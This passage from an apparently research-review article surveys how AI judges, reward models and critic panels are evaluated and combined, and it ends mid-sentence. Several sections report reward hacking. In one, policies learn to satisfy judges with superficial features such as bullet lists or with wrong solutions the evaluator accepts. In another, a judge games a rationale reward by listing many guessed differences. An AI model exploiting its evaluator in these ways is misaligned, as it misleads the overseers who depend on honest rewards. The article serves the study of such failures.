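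However, aggregation doesn't always beat the best model. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money while the campaigns were still running. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, and no combination of models did better. But with only 30 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87. An overseer choosing a model in advance also doesn't know which one will do best.

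Rationales can also help choose the panel. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, had 25 models answer 350 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and planning, none about the future. They converted the models' written reasoning into numbers, averaged these for each model, and grouped models with similar averages. They took the most typical model from each of three groups. On two forecasting benchmarks, the three models' combined answers were more accurate than those of all 25, at about a fifth of the cost. Choosing the models that differed most from each other didn't consistently help.

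This method makes some use of the text without asking a model to judge whose argument is best, so a persuasive rationale can't sway the forecast. The numbers may reflect writing style as much as reasoning, but that matters little if they identify models that make different errors. However, the method doesn't use anything the models write about the question at hand, including the doubtful article that a supervisor that could search might have checked.

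## AI judges with equal accuracy and different reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces spurious correctness, the share of a judge's right verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason. In its example, someone tells a chatbot that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One reply sympathises and adds a short bulleted list of ways to recover. Another explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. Most people would prefer the first reply because of its sympathy. An AI judge also prefers it, but its rationale is that a bulleted list is easier to scan.

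A judge's bad reason does no harm if an overseer only wants to know which of these two replies is better, but it matters when verdicts serve as rewards. A generative reward model compares the replies of a model in training (the policy) with some alternative, and the policy learns to write more of whatever wins. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the policy gets +1 when the judge prefers its reply to one that another model wrote in advance, and −1 otherwise. The policy has to learn to sympathise if the judge prefers sympathy, but if the judge prefers bulleted lists, the policy can get the same reward by adding bullets to a cold reply, which makes the reply no better.

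In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy's accuracy on reasoning problems rose at first, then dropped sharply while its reward kept increasing, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Accuracy didn't collapse when the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for just 1% of the problems.

### Two judges and two trained policies

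A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether a policy can exploit the judge in this way. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of paired replies where the better reply is known.

| Test set | Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| | Spurious correctness | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench2 | Accuracy | 87.9% | 88.5% |
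| | Spurious correctness | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | Accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| | Spurious correctness | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

To measure spurious correctness, the study needs a reference rationale for each pair of replies. Gemini 3 Pro reads the reference, picks out the factors that decided the preference, and checks whether the judge's rationale names them. The study combines the results in two formulas:

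spurious correctness = right verdicts with a failed rationale / all right verdicts

fidelity score = right verdicts with a passed rationale / all verdicts

The fidelity score is therefore accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, the score is 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B. RRM-32B is slightly more accurate, but its fidelity score is 14 points lower.

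The grader also fails vague rationales, such as "A is more detailed than B". Some rationales counted as spurious may therefore come from judges that found the right flaw but described it loosely.

The collapse is striking, but the comparison covers only two judges, and they differ in size and training as well as in their rationales. Qwen3-14B is also from the same model family as the policy. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse.

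Lai and colleagues offer broader evidence from all seven judges they used to train policies. A judge's fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.95 with the trained policy's average benchmark score, while its accuracy correlated at only 0.37. However, most of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. On the other two test sets, leaving it out raises the correlation for accuracy from 0.38 and 0.22 to about 0.65. Fidelity still predicts the policy's score better than accuracy does on all three test sets, but with only six judges the difference could be due to chance.

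The published correlations also imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B scored about 55 on average, compared with 53.9 before training. The collapse may therefore have erased earlier gains without leaving the policy much worse than it was before training.

### Stronger judges and the author of the references

Stronger models gave better reasons, although their accuracy was hardly higher. These are some of the results:

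| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Same, RewardBench2 | Same, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 73.7% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 67.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 69.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 77.5% | 61.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
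| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9% | 57.0% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 54.0% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 47.4% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |

All seven models are within four points of each other in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but their rates of spurious correctness range from 5.6% to 37.9%. Most models gave better rationales when they reasoned at length first, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gave worse ones on all three sets. Labs have since released stronger models, which may well have lower rates of spurious correctness.

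Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, graded the other judges' rationales against them, and had the lowest spurious correctness on every set. Part of its lead must come from agreeing with itself. On RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference, it was given the right answer before writing each reference rationale, even for pairs it would have judged differently. Its own verdict on PPE-Preference was wrong 37% of the time. Those pairs don't affect its spurious correctness, which counts only right verdicts, but another judge that got such a pair right was graded against a justification that Gemini 3 Pro wrote to fit the given answer and wouldn't have reached by itself.

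The problem is smaller on HelpSteer3, where the references summarise comments from three human annotators. Gemini 3 Pro still did best there, and GPT-5 with thinking, from a different company, came second on all three sets. So the ranking probably does reflect some real difference in the quality of rationales, though the exact percentages for Gemini 3 Pro mean little. (It didn't have the highest fidelity on PPE-Preference either, because its accuracy was low.)

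Lai and colleagues also had people grade 53 rationales that Qwen3-14B gave for correct verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro's grades matched the human grades well, with an F1 score of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect agreement). But the people, like Gemini, were comparing the rationales with the references, so the check supports Gemini's grading but not the quality of the references.

### Rewarding the verdict only with a sound rationale

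The same grading can improve a judge. In the usual training method, the judge gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if the verdict was right and the rationale passed. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a cheaper grader. The last column below gives the average benchmark score of a policy trained with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

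| Judge, from Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Reward for verdict and rationale | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. Rewarding the rationale as well improved both accuracy and reasons. In a smaller version with Qwen3-8B as the judge, the policy's scores were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7.

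These gains in the policy's score, 2.3 and 2.1 points over training on verdicts alone, come largely from two of the eight benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard. AI judges mark open-ended answers on both, so they may share some of the preferences that the policy learned to satisfy. On the other six, the gains average about 1.7 and 0.9 points. The policy trained with the better 8B judge scored slightly lower on those six than it had before training, 54.8 compared with 55.3.

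### Human reasons, one point at a time

A pass or fail grade doesn't show how much of the relevant reasoning a judge found. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this by splitting human reasons into separate points. They used 1,000 pairs of replies from HelpSteer3, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 turned the annotators' comments on each pair into a list of three to seven specific faults, leaving out praise, vague remarks and points the annotators disagreed on.

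In one example, a user asks for advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance", with a limit of 100. The human list has four points:

- Reply A leaves out the product name, Tips.
- Reply A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Reply A goes over 100 characters.
- Reply B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose reply B, as the annotators did. The rationale from o3 contained three of the four points, and the one from o3-mini contained none. The o3-mini rationale praised B's emoji and the heading that announced the character limit, but did not check whether A had kept to the limit.

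To score a rationale, a grading model pairs each human point with at most one of the judge's reasons and gives the pair a score from 0 (missing or too vague) to 1 (fully stated). The pairing must be one-to-one, or a single broad complaint could earn credit for several faults. If H is the number of human points for a pair of replies and M is the highest total score that any allowed pairing gives, then

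rationale consistency = the average of M / H over all pairs of replies

In the example, o3 scores 3/4 = 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0.

Across 19 models, accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but with large exceptions. For example, o3-mini had almost 50% lower rationale consistency than o3 at similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower consistency than Gemini 3 Pro at about the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive alignment. That term usually refers to a model that hides its goals, and there is no evidence of intent here.

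The best models scored only about 0.4, which is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. Each list pools comments from several annotators, so one careful person might also miss many of the points. The limit of five reasons per judge does little to explain the low scores, since the average list has 4.4 points.

The measurement seems fairly robust. Two grading models gave almost the same scores (R² = 0.98), and the ranking of judges was similar on 207 creative-writing examples from other annotators (rank correlation 0.85). Human comments make a better reference than rationales written by one of the models in the comparison.

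Wang and colleagues then trained judges on a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is average precision, which rewards a judge for listing the human points early. Suppose the human list has four points and the judge gives four reasons. If its first and third reasons match human points, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its third and fourth match instead, its average precision is (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.21.

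With this reward, rationale consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.37, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.21. The reward also led to more accurate verdicts than training on verdicts alone. Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy was 82.9% versus 76.8% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and 84.6% versus 80.3% for a larger one. A policy trained with the better judge scored 69.1% versus 62.0% on creative-writing prompts. On hard general prompts it scored 21.2% versus 19.1%, but the error margins of those two scores overlap.

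Training on verdicts alone made the judge's rationales less thorough. The share that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding only the rationale didn't work either, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

A third team, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), found the same decline in *RightDiff*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to list the differences between two replies, mark each as material or immaterial, and base its verdict on the material ones. Further training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs from 74.5% to 75.1%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 10.8% to 22.5%. Rewarding the rationale as well raised accuracy to 77.7% and reduced spurious correctness to 4.6%. An AI model again produced the references, this time one from the same Qwen family as the judge.

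Judges can also game a reward for rationales. When Chen and colleagues removed the limit on how many differences could earn credit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair of replies instead of 3.3, in effect guessing until one matched.

### Judges that give no reasons

All these comparisons are between judges that write rationales. A judge that gives only a verdict can't be spuriously correct in the same sense, and it may train a policy just as well. Chen and colleagues trained the same policy with several different judges. With their best judge, the policy's average score on two benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 48.7. With Skywork-RM, which outputs a number and no text, it rose to 47.1. None of the other judges they hadn't trained themselves did better than Skywork-RM, including those that write rationales.

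In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing judges of up to 14 billion parameters either to answer immediately or to reason first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons.

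This apparent evidence against rationales is weaker than the count of seven suggests. The margin was statistically clear in only five settings. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning may not explain the difference. The final ratings came from another AI model, which also answered without reasoning and so might share the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different model compared a sample of the stories, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

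The answer-only judges didn't prevent exploitation either. In one setting where the answer-only judge had won, 94% of its policy's best-rated outputs began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for the verdict, the method that made rationales worse in the three earlier studies. They suggest, but didn't test, that such judges may learn reasoning that supports the right labels in training but becomes unreliable once the policy's writing changes. If they are right, both their result and the earlier ones imply that writing a rationale gives no protection unless something checks it.

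### Valid reasons that aren't in the reference

A person could prefer the sympathetic reply because it says to wait until tomorrow to analyse what went wrong. That is a good reason, but a grader looking for sympathy might fail it. Lai and colleagues accept this objection in principle, but argue that it matters little in practice because the strongest models rarely fail. Their argument is less convincing because one of those models wrote the references.

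Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, build a method on this objection. They point out that a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on false claims. Their alternative treats the rationale as a decision certificate, an argument that has to support its own verdict. It gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- Soundness measures whether its claims are true of the two replies and whether its inferences follow. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim behind it.
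- Coverage measures how many of the important issues it addresses. A separate model lists up to six issues beforehand without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

Decision support depends on fixed weights for each type of task. For code, they are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale proves only that reply A is more correct than reply B. In the worst case, B could be better on every other criterion, so the support for A is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the verdict isn't secure. If the rationale also proves that A follows the instructions better, the worst case is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and A wins regardless of completeness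 and clarity.

This method replaces the reference rationale with a reference list of criteria, which can also leave something out. The weights for general conversation cover correctness, instructions, completeness and clarity but not sympathy, so the best reason in the opening example would have to count under one of those criteria instead.

Sun and colleagues used the scores to choose training examples. They collected eight judgments for each pair of replies. When all eight had the right verdict, the judge could learn nothing from the verdicts alone, but they could still train it to prefer the best-argued judgment to the worst. Compared with using only verdicts from the same data, the full method raised accuracy on one benchmark from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the pairs with equal verdicts also raised the match with human reasons from 0.22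 to 0.26, on a scale like that of Wang and colleagues, although they used no human reasons in training. This makes it less likely that the judge had only learned to satisfy one particular grader.

### Sound reasons and actual ones

A rationale can match human reasons, or support its verdict perfectly, without being faithful to how the judge reached that verdict. If a judge chose the reply for its bulleted list but wrote about sympathy, its spurious correctness would be zero, yet a policy could still exploit its preference for lists. Rewarding good rationales could make this worse by training the judge to give reasons people like to read.

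The results suggest that rationale training improved more than the wording. Three studies compared it with training on verdicts alone and reported more accurate verdicts on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether stylistic differences mislead a judge. If only the wording had changed, the verdicts would have stayed the same. In the study by Chen and colleagues, accuracy was 76.1% with the reward for rationales and 71.8% without it. This evidence is indirect, because a judge can become less dependent on style and still misreport its reasons in many cases.

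Sun and colleagues tested whether rationales respond to the evidence they mention. They edited one reply in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, then had the judge compare the pair again. After training, Llama's rationales reflected the change 89% of the time, up from 65%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true 11% of the time, down from 34%. This shows that the rationales depend on what is in the replies but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, not that they describe how the model decided.

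An overseer can check more directly by ignoring the rationale and looking at patterns in the verdicts. In the opening example, the overseer could remove the bullets from the sympathetic reply and see whether the judge still prefers it. *JudgeProfile* (2026) similarly uses statistics to estimate how much weight each judge gives to 87 attributes of a reply. The estimates suggest that Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. If the model's rationales mostly discussed correctness, an overseer would have reason to doubt them.

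### Unequal votes for equally accurate judges

These results matter for panels because the usual rules treat judges with equal accuracy alike. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) cites Nitzan and Paroush's 1982 proof that, if voters are independent, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p / (1 − p)). Using accuracy on HelpSteer3, the weights are 1.05 for Qwen3-14B and 1.08 for RRM-32B, so RRM-32B would get slightly more weight despite giving worse reasons.

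The formula is correct under its assumptions, but one of them is that accuracy stays the same on new items. Suppose that in a test set, the reply with more bullets is better 75% of the time. Two judges always choose that reply, and a third reads the content and is also right 75% of the time. Since the first two always agree, the majority vote is right 75% of the time too. Now a policy learns to add bullets to good and bad replies alike, so the number of bullets no longer predicts quality. The first two judges and the majority vote fall to 50%, while the third judge stays at 75%. An overseer with only the old verdicts could not have told from accuracy which judge would stay reliable, but faithful rationales would have shown that the first two were relying on bullets.

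So judges with equal accuracy may deserve unequal weights, especially when a policy is learning from their verdicts. The case for this is still theoretical. No published study seems to have weighted the votes of a panel of AI judges by the soundness of their rationales. The existing methods use only the verdicts:

- Kohli tried weights estimated from the pattern of votes, which lowered the panel's accuracy on the sentence pairs by 1.3 points. Weights based on error correlations helped on one benchmark and did worse than a plain majority on another.
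- *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also learns weights from votes. In simulations with six independent judges of unequal quality, these weights did better than equal ones.

*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* reports that, in question answering, a model that reads several answers with their rationales does better than a majority vote on the answers alone. This evidence is indirect because the models are solving problems rather than judging, and the model that reads their answers can also use its own knowledge. Filtering critiques before a vote is also related, but it removes individual claims without changing the judges' weights.

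An overseer could weight judges or single verdicts. To weight judges, the overseer would measure fidelity on items with known answers and give more weight to judges with high scores. Weighting single verdicts works only if sound rationales accompany right verdicts more often than wrong ones. Spurious correctness can't be used to test this because it leaves out the wrong verdicts. The grader also needs a reference based on the right answer, and for a new item the overseer has neither the reference nor the answer.

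Two findings give some reason to doubt that the second approach would work. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that the quality of a model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. In the ACE data, rationale scores helped in choosing forecasters but barely helped in choosing individual forecasts. Weighting judges therefore looks more promising than weighting individual verdicts.

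The decision-certificate score would be the easiest to try on a panel, since it needs no reference rationale or known answer. Sun and colleagues used it only to select training data. A fair test would have to include the scoring model itself as a judge, because a model that can list the important differences between two replies can probably also pick the better one.

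## Critics that each find different flaws

In the opening example, only one of the five judges noticed that the median function fails on lists of even length, and the other four outvoted it. Voting discards the most information in cases like this. The four high scores are weak evidence against the flaw, because those judges may never have considered lists of even length.

Suppose three AI judges each write a critique of a program with one real flaw, and each finds the flaw 40% of the time, independently of the others. All three miss it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one finds it 78% of the time. Two or more find it only 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35% of the time. Only one judge finds it the other 43% of the time, and a majority vote would leave it out.

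Critics also raise false objections, and someone has to check them. If each critic raises an average of 0.5 false objections, the pooled list from three critics contains an average of 1.5.

| Critics | At least one finds the flaw | A majority finds it | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 92% | 32% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 4.5 |

Adding critics makes the vote worse, since each critic is more likely to miss the flaw than to find it. The pooled list of objections becomes more complete, but each new critic adds more false objections for every extra flaw found. The third critic raises the chance of finding the flaw by 14 percentage points and adds 0.5 false objections on average, or about 3.5 for each extra flaw found. For the ninth critic, this ratio is 74. If only one program in ten has a flaw, both ratios are ten times as high.

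An overseer could catch just as many flaws without reading the critiques, by rejecting every program that any critic objects to. But with three critics, if false objections are spread at random, this rule would also reject about 78% of sound programs. The critiques let someone check each objection and reject only the programs with a confirmed flaw.

Real critics tend to find the same easy flaws, so pooling their critiques gains less than this. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, and each critic finds 70% of the easy flaws but only 10% of the hard ones. Each critic still finds 40% of all flaws on average, but three critics together now find 62%, and at least two of the three find 41%. Requiring a majority keeps 78% of the easy flaws but only 3% of the hard ones, while the pooled critiques include 27% of the hard ones.

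### Letting a minority reject

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how many errors a majority vote lets through. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. The majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes out of 14 were enough to reject an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

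Most of the four-vote rule's rejections are still wrong. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 would be invalid, and the rule would reject about 23 of those along with 42 valid ones. Jain and colleagues used only the judges' labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether reading the objections would have separated the 23 from the 42. They also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

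Pooling the judges' rationales also can't help when no judge objects to invalid feedback. Fewer than four judges objected to 69% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than the panel did under the four-vote rule, though it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether critiques help human reviewers. They trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to quote passages of code and comment on what was wrong with them. To get known bugs, they paid reviewers to insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The reviewers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

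CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues could choose a point along this trade-off. For each program, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

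predicted human rating + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Raising the modifier makes the critic list more bugs, both real and false. A single critic that writes more therefore has much the same drawback as a panel that pools its critiques.

Human reviewers could tell some of CriticGPT's false objections from the real ones, at least according to the other reviewers who rated the edited critiques. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than people produced when working alone. CriticGPT alone did not achieve as good a combination at any setting of its length modifier.

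CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This gap overstates the effect of reading a critique, because CriticGPT also chose which answers to re-examine. Some critiques may also have persuaded reviewers to mark down good answers.

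False alarms are still common in newer work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions and found that they raised fewer false alarms when asked only for a verdict than when also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the longer prompt, if 10% of functions were defective, 34.7% of rejections would be of correct code based on the study's adjudicated error rates, or 59.2% based on its audited labels. If 30% were defective, the figures would be 12.1% and 27.3%.

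This is a drawback of asking for text, and the study recommends the short prompt when an automated system uses only the decision. A developer who can check the reported fault may still prefer the longer prompt. Asking the same reviewer again doesn't remove many false alarms. Of 167 rejections of correct programs, a second review reversed 28 and repeated the other 139. Repeated objections from one model are therefore much weaker evidence than the independent ones in the worked example.

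### Merging several reviews

In *AIME*, Patel, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) merged critiques simply by joining them end to end. Six copies of GPT-4o each reviewed one aspect of a program: syntax, logic, correctness, readability, running time or redundancy. For comparison, a single critic covered all six within the same total length. GPT-4o then turned the critique into feedback and rewrote the program, up to ten times.

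In one case, a program failed all its tests. The correctness critic found nothing wrong with it, but the logic critic reported an error. After a rewrite, the program passed every test. Under a majority vote among the critics, that error could easily have gone unreported.

The six critics' error detection rate on programs that failed at least one test was 53–62% higher than the single critic's for 39 hard problems, and 38–57% higher for 20 problems from another benchmark. But Patel and colleagues counted an error as detected if the text contained a phrase such as "has a logical error", whether or not the critic had found the real error. They also left out programs that passed every test, so a critic that called every program faulty would have scored 100%.

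The share of tests that the rewritten programs passed is a better measure, because a false objection can lead to a worse program. These are the results on the hard problems:

| Topics | One critic for all topics | One critic per topic |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 83.7% | 89.3% |
| Syntax, logic, correctness | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| Readability, running time, redundancy | 80.7% | 77.4% |

With all six topics, separate critics did better by almost six points. With only the three topics most relevant to passing tests, the advantage was about one point, within the variation between runs. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from letting the critic that looked for errors ignore readability and running time, rather than from pooling what different critics noticed.

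*SWR-Bench* (2025) tested merging on reviews of real code changes. An AI reviewer examined the same change up to ten times, and another model call merged the reports. In another version, the reports came from different models. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), merging raised F1 by up to 43.67% on 1,000 code changes. F1 combines recall, the share of real defects that the review reports, with precision, the share of reported defects that are real. Unlike the detection rate in the GPT-4o experiment, it penalises false alarms. Merging improved recall more than precision, and false alarms remained the main obstacle to a better score.

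In the worked example, false alarms limit how much a simple pool gains from more critics. F1 rises from 0.42 with one critic to 0.48 with three, then falls back to 0.42 with five because false objections accumulate faster than new flaws turn up. For a larger pool to help, the person or model that merges the reports has to remove some of the false objections.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also pools repeated independent readings of code to find the limit of what AI reviewers can detect. It uses the results of running the code to decide which reports are correct, and gives the false-positive rate alongside every recall figure. Without that rate, a reader can't tell a better panel from one that objects more often.

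Pooling also can't do much with very weak critics. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on files that instruct coding agents how to work on a project. Two products that wrote substantial reviews caught only 3.9% and 3.2% of the flaws that human reviewers had flagged. Even if their errors were independent, three critics that each find 4% of flaws would together find less than 12%. (They may have found real flaws that the humans missed, which this measure doesn't count.)

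The AI reviewers sometimes praised a flaw as a strength. One instruction file mentioned a directory that didn't exist. The human reviewer pointed this out, but an AI reviewer listed the folder structure among the file's strengths. If a pooled review included both comments, the reader would have to decide between them, which would be easy here because anyone can check whether the directory exists.

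### Filtering before the vote

Another way to use critiques is to score them first and let only the best ones vote. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, do this with a judge called DeepSeek-GRM-27B:

1. The judge reads a question and several answers in random order. It writes criteria that suit the question, critiques the answers, and scores each from 1 to 10.
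2. It repeats this 8 or 32 times. The criteria and critiques vary by chance.
3. A second model gives each judgment a number for how likely it is to be right. It learned to do so from earlier judgments on questions where the best answer was known.
4. The system keeps the half of the judgments with the highest numbers, adds up their scores for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

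Suppose one of eight judgments identifies a serious error in answer A and scores A 2 and answer B 8. The other seven miss the error and score A 8 and B 7. In a plain vote that sums the scores, A wins 58 to 57. If the filter keeps the first judgment and three of the others, B wins 29 to 26. If it discards the first judgment and keeps four of the others, A wins 32 to 28, a wider margin than in the plain vote.

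The results below are average accuracies across four test sets.

| Judgments sampled | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

A filtered vote with eight judgments beat a plain vote with 32, so choosing among the critiques helped more than collecting four times as many. Averaging still mattered, since accuracy was 71.5% when the filter kept only the top judgment out of 32, compared with 72.7% for the top eight and 72.8% for the top sixteen.

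The filter may be adding its own knowledge and not just recognising good critiques. It is about as large as the judge, and it learned from questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues also trained a model from the same base to score answers without any critique. It averaged only 68.6%, so a model of this kind doesn't explain the whole result. But on the test set of objectively correct answers it scored 66.7%, compared with 60.4% for the judge's plain vote of 32. Filtering also produced its largest gain on that set (2.8 points) and its smallest (1.3 points) on the set where the direct scorer was weakest. With four test sets, this pattern is only suggestive. A second filter that saw the scores and answers but not the critiques would have tested this explanation directly.

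Voting can lose the differences between critiques, as it did with another judge in the study, an earlier design called CLoud that writes a critique and then outputs a number. Its critiques varied a lot from one sample to the next, but its numbers hardly did, and voting over eight samples improved its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the differences between the critiques were useful, but voting would have discarded them either way.

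All the critiques in the filtered vote came from one model, so a flaw that this model can't recognise will be absent from all 32. The filter also ranks whole judgments, so if a judgment contains one crucial observation and three mistakes, it has to be kept or discarded as a whole.

Better numerical methods are an alternative to a filter. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) combined several scores per answer and added task-specific criteria to the judge's prompt. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 13.5 points to 85.8%, with no model reading the rationales. The gain isn't directly comparable to the one in the filtering experiment, which used different test sets and judges. Still, a filter that beats a plain vote might not beat a plain vote among judges with better instructions.

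### A rubric and a pass mark

In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) replaced the ranking with a fixed pass mark. GPT-4o-mini judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions on which one answer is objectively correct. Its verdicts were right 61.7% of the time. Other models then scored each judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria and kept only judgments with a weighted average above 4.5. Unlike the graders that compared rationales with a reference, these models scored the judgments without one.

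The rubric weights accuracy and logical soundness at 0.2 each, completeness and relevance at 0.15 each, and fairness, clarity and impact at 0.1 each. A judgment that scores 5 on everything except accuracy passes with an accuracy score of 3 (a weighted average of 4.6) and fails with a 2 (4.4). A well-written judgment of doubtful accuracy can therefore pass.

The abstract describes three scoring models, but the main results come from two, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

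| Judgments kept | Share with the right verdict |
|---|---|
| All 350 | 61.7% |
| Those that passed with one model and a one-sentence rubric | 68.9% |
| Those where the average of two models' scores passed | 75.6% |
| Those that passed with both models separately | 77.3% |

The improvements of about 15.55% and 8.37% in the abstract are percentage-point differences (77.26 minus 61.71, and 77.26 minus 68.89). Both are gains in the precision of the judgments that survived, not in accuracy on all 350 pairs. The overall figures also weight each subject by its original number of questions, regardless of how many of its judgments survived.

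Li and colleagues don't report how many judgments failed, but some of the counts can be worked out from the percentages. GPT-4o-mini had 51 right verdicts on the 98 reasoning questions. Keeping only the judgments whose average score from the two models met the pass mark left a set that was 70.27% right, which can only be 26 out of 37. The pass mark therefore removed 61 of the 98 judgments, including 25 that were right. By the same reasoning, requiring both models to pass a judgment removed at least 116 of the 350. An overseer who needs a verdict on every item would not get one for the removed items.

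A simple rule that ignores the rationales could produce a similar gain. Suppose the overseer keeps a verdict only when a second judge independently reaches the same one, and this judge is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, the share of kept verdicts that are right is

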